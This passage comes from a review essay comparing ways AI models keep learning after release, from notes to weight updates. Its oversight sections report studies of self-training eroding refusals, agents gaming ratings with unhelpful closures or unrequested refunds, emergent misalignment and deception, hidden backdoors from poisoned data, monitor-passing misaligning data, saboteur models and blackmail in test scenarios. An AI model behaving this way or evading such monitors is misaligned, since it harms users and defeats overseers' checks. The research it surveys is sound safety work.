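In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a model's context can't keep growing as the model learns from more users. Memory is the first obstacle. If one employee's work came to 100,000 tokens a day (an invented figure), 125 working days would produce 12.5 million tokens. At the 320 kilobytes per token given earlier for Llama 3, they would take up about 4 terabytes of working data, enough to fill 50 H100 chips. Newer designs can store much less data for each token, and Patel suggests that a model may be able to keep a full week of work in its context by the end of 2027.

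The second argument is that compression helps people generalise. Patel points to people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors, and concludes that learning means turning observations into intuitions. Patel considers notes a poor substitute for this. If a student tried the saxophone for the first time, wrote down what went wrong and handed the notes to another beginner, the second student still couldn't play, however good the notes became.

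Human memory is weak evidence about language models, though, and compression doesn't have to happen in the weights. In the Sokoban experiment, extracted lessons worked better than raw logs even within the context. The saxophone example also concerns a skill that is hard to put into words, whereas a model that can already program only needs to be told about the database. Notes should therefore work best for facts and preferences, and worst for abilities the model lacks.

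Patel also concedes that moving experience into the weights takes a lot of data. A model can learn from a single example in its context, while training usually needs far more data than one user's session provides. So the essay supports developing better training methods more than it supports using the existing ones.

### The case for leaving the model alone

People who favor keeping the weights fixed accept that training uses data inefficiently but think this matters little, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that if that training makes the model good at learning within a session, the weights don't need to change again.

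Text also has practical advantages. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, point out that people can inspect and edit external memory and transfer it to other agents, whereas an adapter requires access to the weights, which customers who rent a model through an API often lack. Microsoft's *EvoLib*, a system for this situation, extracts skills from successful attempts and insights from mistakes, merges similar entries, and gives more weight to those that prove useful later. Microsoft says it outperformed other memory systems in mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. The company also says that "memory alone is not learning", so it agrees with Patel that compression is valuable but disagrees about where to keep the result.

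Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* argues for improving the software around a model instead of the model itself. Salesforce benefits if customers do this, because it sells software that runs AI agents for businesses. The article says that a company can see, test and undo every change outside the weights, and that a failed experiment wastes seconds instead of days of retraining. It adds that better base models arrive every few months anyway, while the improvements around them belong to the customer and build on one another. Its example is two imaginary teams, one of which has a much better agent after three months.

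*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang and co-authors, 2026) found that improvements to an agent compounded only when the optimisation process checked for regressions. Salesforce itself warns that a badly designed system can make a harmful change persist. For example, if the system rewards closed support cases, the agent may learn to close them with short, unhelpful answers.

Deleting a note may not remove its information. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) explains that an agent may have copied the same information into summaries, search indexes and caches. Still, software can find and delete those copies, which is much easier than removing one fact from billions of weights.

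### Notes can interfere with one another

External memory avoids overwriting weights, but a model that relies on it can still forget. The model can read only so much text at once, so old and new notes compete for space, and the software may retrieve the wrong ones. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) measured this with a frozen model in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and BabyAI. The agent worked through 200 examples of an easier task and then 200 of a harder one, storing either full records of its attempts or general lessons drawn from them. The table shows success on new examples of the harder task.

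| What was in memory | ALFWorld, full records | ALFWorld, lessons | BabyAI, full records | BabyAI, lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 54% | 49% | 49% |
| Harder task only | 80.5% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Easier task, then harder task | 71.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Full records worked better than general lessons when they all came from the same task, but adding experience of an easier task made them less useful. In ALFWorld, the easier task was to put an object somewhere, and the harder one was to clean it first. Records of the easier task didn't include the washing step. Success dropped by 26.1 points on cases the agent couldn't solve without memory, and rose by 4.6 points on the others. General lessons transferred better because they didn't prescribe every action.

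How the software divides up the lessons also matters, and a larger benefit from earlier experience can accompany worse overall performance. In BabyAI, storing each lesson separately increased that benefit from 9 points to 15. But because the agent started much lower, it finished at 47.0%, compared with 55.0% when the software stored each attempt's lessons together.

Coding agents face the same risk. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a repair rule learned from one family of bugs can enter the prompt for another through shared memory, and calls the resulting losses "cross-family interference".

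### How much agents gain from memory

Many memory tests give an agent a finished history and ask questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) objects that this shows whether the agent can find old information, and usually not whether it became more capable during the test. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, address this by running each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem:

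gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points still available. The benchmark covers six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

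| Model | Form of memory | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad edited by the model | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves ten stored memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad edited by the model | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a growing playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |

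Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did as well with the same model. Each sequence also had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything, because a memory system matters most when the history no longer fits in the context window. Agents often held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback, and neither a longer context nor a larger notebook would necessarily fix that. The team didn't test any method that updates weights, so the results don't show whether training would have done better.

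Results also depend on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that agents could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows. On the ordinary sequences, bad memory designs did almost as well as good ones, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which gives agents 100 connected subtasks in each of five areas, found that working through them in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and subject.

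Long sequences of professional work are still difficult for newer models. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 tasks written by professionals, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The models' weights stay fixed, but their notes and skills persist. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Allowing one revision after feedback raised completion by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. These scores measure learning less directly than Asawa and colleagues' gain does, because a stronger model may pass more levels without using its notes. One failure also ends a task, so the levels after it count as failed.

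### Eight methods under one protocol

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, July 2026) compares notes with weight updates. Most studies of weight updates leave out notes, and *Continual Learning Bench* left out weight updates. The protocol gives a method several stages of experience in a fixed order, lets it update whatever it normally updates, and tests it on every stage after each update. The main comparison used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

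Two of the eight methods change only text. GEPA rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO train all the weights. Cartridges are trained replacements for a document's working data, and In-Place TTT changes some weights while the model reads, then resets them.

For new domains, the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Cartridges and In-Place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

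Harrington and colleagues tested the methods on facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that stayed the same. GEPA learned the most, reaching 24% on the last set of changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. Its advantage may be partly artificial, because its optimiser was rewarded on the validation set, which contained changed facts. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 30% to 15%. Among the methods that train weights, GRPO improved the most, gaining 6.2 points in the second stage without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

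Many of those Wikipedia edits changed only the formatting. When the team removed them and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. SDPO and GRPO each scored about 0.22 out of 1 on the last set, where the original model had scored 0.17. The first version of the test is therefore poor evidence that learning new facts with SDFT corrupts old ones.

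The methods ranked differently when the data drifted slowly. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. Towards the end of the sequence, SDFT reached about 62% on future years, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% throughout. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. However, few future years remained towards the end, and each had only 50 test reports, so a score of 62% on one year is 31 correct answers, six more than guessing would give on average.

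The fourth kind of change came from an agent's own actions. In Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and apply the renamed label to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%. With either method, success was close to zero on ten-step chains. The two methods used different models and different experience, so these results don't show whether notes or weight updates worked better. ACE also had no separate set of test chains.

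No method did best in every setting. The results for SDFT and SDPO don't carry over to the methods described earlier under those names. In the original SDFT, the teacher reads an expert's answer. Harrington and colleagues instead used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its old behaviour. That change alone could explain why their version preserved old skills and was slow to learn changed facts. They describe SDPO as "sequential DPO", which makes better answers more probable relative to worse ones, but the paper they cite for it, by Hübotter and colleagues, is about self-distillation from feedback.

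The team concludes that prompt-based methods alone are not enough in most of these settings. Its main comparison used one small model, and it tested two ways of writing prompts, both of which put all their text in front of every question. A system that retrieved only relevant notes might have forgotten less when the subject changed.

### What notes cost over many queries

Notes are cheap to add, but the model has to read them again for every query. Suppose each query adds a note of B tokens and the software always supplies the whole file. The first query's note costs B tokens to read, and after N queries the file contains N × B. Farhat and colleagues show that the total grows with the square of the number of queries:

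total tokens read = B × (1 + 2 + … + N) = B × N × (N + 1) / 2

If a model saves a 100-token note after each query and rereads all its earlier notes on every new one, it reads about 50 million tokens of notes over 1,000 queries, which costs $50 at $1 per million tokens. Over 10,000 queries, the cost is about $5,000, or 100 times as much. If the software retrieves at most 2,500 tokens of notes per query, the cost is at most $2.50 for 1,000 queries and $25 for 10,000.

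Their own system, GraphMemory, uses that limit. It stores lessons as a network, picks a few that suit the question and follows links to related ones. On a set of financial formula problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70% without memory, 81% with GraphMemory and 85% with ACE, which supplied its whole playbook. Building the memory cost an estimated $24 with GraphMemory and $157 with ACE. On a second financial task, GraphMemory did not improve on the initial 75%, while ACE reached 78%. Retrieval also made each answer about 1.8 times slower. The total cost isn't strictly proportional to the number of queries, because the retriever reads an index that grows with every lesson.

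A weight update has the opposite cost pattern, with a large payment at the start and no notes to read afterwards. Suppose an update costs $50 and replaces 2,500 tokens of notes, which cost $0.0025 per query at the same price:

break-even point = $50 / $0.0025 = 20,000 queries

The company with 200 programmers in the earlier example makes 10,000 requests a day, so it would recover the cost in two days. One programmer making 50 requests a day would need 400 days. If the lesson changed every month, the company would still save money by retraining each time, but the lone programmer would not.

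The calculation assumes that both methods work equally well and that the updated model costs no more to run. If a private version added $0.001 to each query, the saving would fall to $0.0015 and the break-even point would rise to about 33,000 queries. Regression tests and failed training runs could also make the update cost far more than $50. But an agent may call the model dozens of times during one task, reading the notes each time, so it could reach 20,000 queries quickly. A sensible policy is to start with a note and train the model only on lessons that stay true and come up often.

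### The routes side by side

The table rates each route using the experiments described so far. The ratings for speed and cost are rough, because those experiments used models and hardware of very different sizes.

| Route | Speed | Cost per update | Extra cost per answer | Forgetting | Undoing it | Inspection | When the base model is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Immediate | Very low | Grows with the text | Lost when the session ends | Clear the text | Easy | Reuse the text |
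| Notes with retrieval | Seconds to minutes | Low | Small if capped | Useful notes may not be found | Delete the note and its copies | Easy | Reuse the notes, after testing |
| Further training of all weights | Hours | High | None | Often serious; replay helps | Restore an old checkpoint, losing later lessons | Hard | Train again on saved data |
| Context distillation | Hours | High | None | Varies; repeated rounds can fail | Restore an old checkpoint | Lessons easy, weights hard | Distil the saved lessons again |
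| Trained adapter or Cartridge | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Small | Base model safe; answers can suffer while attached | Detach it | Hard | Retrain or convert it |
| Generated adapter | Under a second for a short document | Very low, after costly preparation | Small | Same as a trained adapter | Detach it | Source easy, adapter hard | Train a new generator |
| Memory layer | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Small | Low in the best test | Restore the old slots, unless lessons share them | Hard | Train it again |
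| Growing the network | Hours | High | Higher, as the model is larger | Low in some tests | Remove the additions if the old weights stayed frozen | Hard | Grow and train again |
| Weights that change during reading | Immediate | Low | Varies with the design | Loses details; usually resets | Reset | Hard | Lost |
| New architecture | Weeks or months at full scale | Very high | Varies with the design | Starts without the old knowledge | Return to the old model | Design easy, weights hard | Reuse the design |
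| Self-generated data | Hours | High; adds writing and checking | None | Same as further training; poor filtering adds errors | Restore an old checkpoint | Data easy, weights hard | Reuse the data |
| Direct weight edits | Hours | Moderate; many test runs | None | Little tested | Restore the old values | Edit visible, effect hard to predict | Find a new edit |
| Automated post-training | Hours | High; adds the agent's work | None | Same as further training | Restore an old checkpoint | Logs easy, weights hard | Run the process again |

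## Checking and correcting a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests or deceives users. The results describe the product only while it runs on the weights they tested, which is no longer the case once a model that was not frozen absorbs new experience.

How quickly this assumption fails varies widely by route. A developer that trains a successor on old transcripts may have months to test it, while Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. A hypernetwork can produce a new adapter in a fraction of a second, and test-time training changes weights every thousand tokens or so, partway through a single document. Notes don't change the weights, but a model that reads new notes can still behave differently from the one the developer tested.

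### Why an old test says little about an updated model

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee good behaviour after an update. Two networks can give the same answer to every question and still change differently after the same training step. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. One version has weights of 1 and 1, and a second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both output 1 for an input of 1. After one training step towards a target of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first version outputs 1.21 and the second outputs about 11.

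Bakman and colleagues trained language models that passed tests of safety, privacy and honesty, then misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. The team could hide more bad behaviour in larger models. They built these models to fail this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models would. But because such failures are possible, a developer has to test each new version and can't rely on the results for the last one.

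### Safety losses during self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call self-improvement that unintentionally goes wrong "misevolution". They tested models before and after training on self-generated data, including models from the Absolute Zero self-play project, and found that every model became less safe. When they repeated the self-play and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer became less likely to refuse harmful instructions and avoid phishing sites. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

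*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) reports a similar decline in three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-training. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps.

The problem also occurred when the weights were frozen. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, a written summary of strategies from its earlier work. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, the team wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked an action to past success. For example, a customer service agent might learn that refunds earn good ratings and offer them to people who hadn't asked. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models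 chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the business.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after self-improvement without tracing particular failures to it, so some of the failures could be due to chance or other factors. Liu and colleagues' three models declined, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Comparing self-training with the same amount of training on human-written problems would help show whether self-improvement or further training in general is the cause.

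Repeated context distillation can have the same effect. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially answered safely. The teacher also saw a harmless remark, such as "Excellent", and each updated model became the teacher for the next step. When the teacher wrote the training text, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. On-policy training with the same remark raised compliance to around half. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tested only the model's abilities would have missed the change.

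Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few words and that each round amplifies the shift. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 32 billion weights. It also appeared when a simulated user praised the model's refusals. The team reports results from the point in training where misalignment peaked, so the figures overstate what a typical run would produce. Harmless questions that the team selected to cause the problem did so, but randomly chosen ones did not.

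Small losses can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's compliance with safety rules, about 60% remains after 50 generations (0.99^50). This is a calculation, not a measurement, but it matters for testing because developers can easily miss a 1% loss.

### Broad changes from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the training topic, but a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better and is more stable, so training tends to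 produce it unless an extra KL penalty discourages it.

The newest measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside each dataset's subject. For each behaviour:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

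If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on the same questions with good answers caused almost no shift, so the shift depended on the content of the answers, not just on updating the model.

Both extreme results need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The Qwen model's adapters changed the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have weakened the training. The team trained each combination only once.

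The standard test for misalignment gives one score based on eight questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of adapters with identical scores. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. A developer who tracks only the overall score could approve an update that makes the model much more deceptive.

### What an overseer can do about each kind of change

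An overseer might want to read a change before it takes effect, test it alone, remove it if it causes harm, or find out which experience caused it. Which of these are possible depends largely on how the model stores experience.

| Route | Read it first | Test it alone | Remove it | Trace it to its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Yes, as text | Yes, with and without the note | Delete the note and its copies | Easy if the software records where it came from |
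| Detachable adapter | The training data, but not the weights in any useful sense | Yes, attached and detached | Detach it | To that adapter's own data |
| Merged or full weight update | The training data only | By comparing saved checkpoints | Restore a checkpoint, losing later lessons | Hard after many updates |
| Weights that change during reading | No, the change happens mid-task | Only by replaying the session | Reset | To the text of the session |
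| Direct weight edit | The edit, but its effect is hard to predict | Yes, against the original | Restore the old values if nothing later depends on them | To the editor's log |
| Successor model | The data and training plan | No, too much changes at once | Go back to the predecessor | Very hard |

An overseer can undo an update more reliably when it is kept in a detachable adapter than when the same numbers are merged into the model's weights. Detaching the adapters would undo the damage to every model in Domingues and colleagues' study. If engineers merge an adapter and keep a copy, they can restore the earlier model by subtracting it, but only until another update builds on it. Suppose a model gives a token a score of 1, and a merged update raises it to 3. A later update aims for 2.5, so it subtracts 0.5. If engineers then subtract the first update, the score falls to 0.5, which is further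 from the target than the original score.

Testing each adapter alone doesn't show how they behave together, and an organisation with 20 adapters can combine them in more than a million ways. Developers can remove an adapter, and some researchers are trying to give ordinary weights a similar advantage. For example, Anthropic lists a project that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights so that developers can remove it after training.

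Screening training data offers limited protection, because data can pass the screen and still misalign a model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor. Anthropic also has other defences.

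In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself created a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears mainly when a certain cue is present. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue rose from about 7% to 16%, while the rate without it did not change. The language models had only 4 to 8 billion weights. Better screening of individual examples might not solve this problem. The finding suggests that when a system learns continually, data that passed an earlier check may need another when new data is added.

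Tracing a fault back to particular examples is more promising. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to misalignment. Training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them only 20% of the time. Removing the most influential examples might therefore prevent much of the misalignment that removing all of them would. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for similar links by comparing the gradients of training examples with those of harmful outputs, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from a dataset before training. These methods all require a developer to keep the data, which conflicts with promises to delete users' logs.

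### Testing each version

The most common response to these problems is to run regression tests before each release, as Cursor does. Testing during training can also catch faults. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that an assessment during Claude 4's training exposed several, including agentic misalignment, in which a model in a fictional scenario takes harmful actions such as blackmail.

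When a model is updated often, engineers who compare each version only with the one before may approve every step of a long decline. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and each update cuts that rate by 1%. After one update it refuses about 94%, and a test with 1,000 requests can't reliably detect the difference. After ten updates it refuses about 86%, and the same test would easily detect the drop in a comparison with the original model.

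In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. This reveals rare mistakes quickly only if those users send enough requests. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 answers. If Cursor sent it 1% of Tab's 400 million daily requests, the new version would make about 17 such mistakes in the first hour. The company with 200 programmers makes 10,000 requests a day, so a 1% rollout there would have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a mistake in a day. Someone also has to notice the mistake, as Cursor's staff did with Composer's reward failures.

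### Going back to a safe version

Rollback helps only if the older version is safe under current conditions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI systems that repeatedly rewrote an agent's program to make it cheaper to run. One shortcut was to remember that a user had permission for an action instead of checking every time. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules to let someone else withdraw the permission.

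The software that chose which program to run still had the old test scores, so in 22 of 48 runs it kept using an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. When the team reran the tests and updated the scores, all 48 runs ended with a correct program, though three of these failed on safety in separate tests. Another common rule, keeping the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, also left unsafe programs running. Going back to a version that passes the current tests, or pausing if none does, avoided this.

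These experiments changed programs and left the model's weights alone. Rolling back weights would also cost the model its later lessons.

### Human approval

Fan and colleagues, whose 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights, ask for human approval of each new version. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a review can work. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the test covered only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

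A human reviewer also relies on the tests being sound. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers revise an automated evaluator using outputs it previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots. Human approval based on that evaluator's scores then adds little assurance. The evaluator should therefore stay outside the self-improvement loop, and some of its tests should be hidden from both the model and the agent training it.

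People can't approve every change when a model learns by the fastest routes. A model that updates its weights 128 times while reading one document would need 128 approvals. People can instead approve limits in advance, such as which weights may change, how far they may move and when they must reset.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change that the provider specified in advance and documented for the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks developers to update a model's safety report when the report's argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed what the model can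 do. If the change was deliberate, the developer should finish the new assessment before release. This rule doesn't work well for a long series of small updates, because each one may be too small to count as material.

### Correcting faults by further training

Further training can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, the model no longer showed misalignment in their tests. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a possible "emergent alignment", in which training on narrow good behaviour makes a model better behaved in general.

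Anthropic has also had AI agents design further training to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best method improved safety scores, worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic cautions that the training may have damaged abilities it didn't measure. It also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training a model that keeps learning would face.

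A correction can also hide a fault without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested common remedies for emergent misalignment and found that the models looked much better, or entirely fixed, on standard questions. But the bad behaviour returned when the questions were changed to resemble the training data. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python strings. After correcting a coding assistant, a developer therefore needs to test it on prompts that resemble the logs it learned from, as well as on standard questions.

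## The argument that the principle matters more than the mechanism

The routes described so far differ in speed, cost, forgetting and ease of oversight. One line of thought treats these differences as secondary, because what counts is whether a system keeps what it learns at all. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gains that vanish with the context cannot build on one another for long.
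2. Any mechanism that makes gains last serves the purpose.
3. Several such mechanisms exist, so the failure of one does not block the rest.

Therefore, forecasts and plans should turn on whether experience is absorbed, not on how.

This numbered form is a reconstruction, since no known source states the whole argument. A personal note published online, *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, comes closest. It starts from AI pioneer Herbert Simon's definition of learning as any more or less permanent change in a system's capacity to adapt to its environment. By that definition, adding a software test that catches a recurring mistake also counts as learning, if the test persists and affects later behaviour. The definition thus separates durable changes from temporary ones, wherever the system stores them. This covers premise 2 and part of premise 1, but the note draws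 no conclusion about forecasts. It ends with a question about mechanisms, namely what each way of storing experience gains and sacrifices.

### Turing, Sutton and Silver

The goal is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) said, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." Turing imagined a machine whose programs could modify themselves when there was good reason to. After a while, the programs might have changed beyond recognition but still give the desired results, much more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master but added much more by independent work.

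That remark, like the argument, puts the goal ahead of the means. Turing's next sentence supports the argument less, because he said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, but "this of course does not get us very far". A machine that can make lasting changes to itself still needs a way to find changes that improve it. Turing also thought that the machine would need contact with people to adapt to their standards, and he did not expect it to build up many instructions unaided.

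More recent support comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", which let a system discover things for itself.

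The essay suggests that the details researchers argue about today may matter little in the long run, but not that all mechanisms are equally good. Sutton singles out search and learning because they keep improving with more computation, whereas hand-built knowledge helps at first and then plateaus. A rule file that a programmer maintains by hand is durable, but on this view its benefits would plateau too. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed also argue that synthetic data is "a big mistake", which would rule out much of the work on self-generated training data.

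The clearest support for Premise 2 is a footnote in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that AI agents will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Language models have mostly worked in short episodes, carrying little or nothing from one to the next. Future agents would learn over a continuous stream lasting months or years. In the footnote, Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns by trial and error, and add that the adaptation "may happen by any means", such as changing weights or adapting within the context.

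Silver and Sutton are much stricter about where the experience comes from. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. They expect a stronger agent to outgrow any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data. They also want rewards to measure consequences, so a health assistant would learn from a user's heart rate and sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. Without this contact with reality, they warn, an agent becomes an echo chamber of existing human knowledge. Silver and Sutton therefore leave open how experience is stored but restrict where it comes from, and the three premises omit that restriction.

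### The forecasts of Amodei and Douglas

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". That December, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither named a method, so both statements fit the view that one route or another will work.

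In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said continual learning had a good chance of being solved within a year or two and mentioned longer contexts as one of several ideas for solving it. He also said that AI could get most of the way to its largest effects without continual learning, because broad training and learning within the context might be enough. If Amodei is right, forecasters should give less weight both to how models absorb experience and to whether they do, which differs from the argument's conclusion.

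Whether Douglas's forecast came true depends on what counts as satisfying. By December 2026, Cursor was updating a model from live use every few hours, and coding agents routinely carried notes and skills from one task to the next. But models trained with published methods still lose earlier lessons or other abilities over long sequences of updates, and the best system in the *Continual Learning Exam* completed fewer than a quarter of its tasks. Anthropic and other developers may have better unpublished methods. On the public evidence, the forecast was right about useful products but too optimistic about models learning in anything close to the way a new employee does.

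Other specialists' forecasts vary widely. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a post on LessWrong, reports a small survey of AI safety researchers. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that agents of this kind would be widespread within three years, and the highest and lowest answers to each of the three forecasting questions were 70 percentage points apart. The post also collects public forecasts, including one from February 2026 in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected skills and context to solve most of the problem within the year. Mowshowitz reasoned that developers release a better model every few months, so anyone who had trained lessons into the old one would have to start again or stay a model behind.

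### Premise 1: whether gains need to enter the model

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for a conversation that someone deletes, but few products today delete everything. Dean Ball, another of the commentators quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, describes Claude Opus 4.6 looking through old projects on the same computer before starting a new one. The model found that a dataset had caused a problem two months earlier and planned around it. The gain outlasted the session without any weight changing. Models are also getting better at ignoring notes that don't apply, according to *When Memories Get Good*, which contrasts Claude with Kimi K2.5, which tends to bring up whatever is at the start of its context.

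How far this can go depends partly on how much experience fits into a context. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that if an agent records its work as screenshots, a million tokens cover at most half an hour, and eight months take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work. Whether a context can hold a job's worth of experience therefore depends on what the agent has to record for that job.

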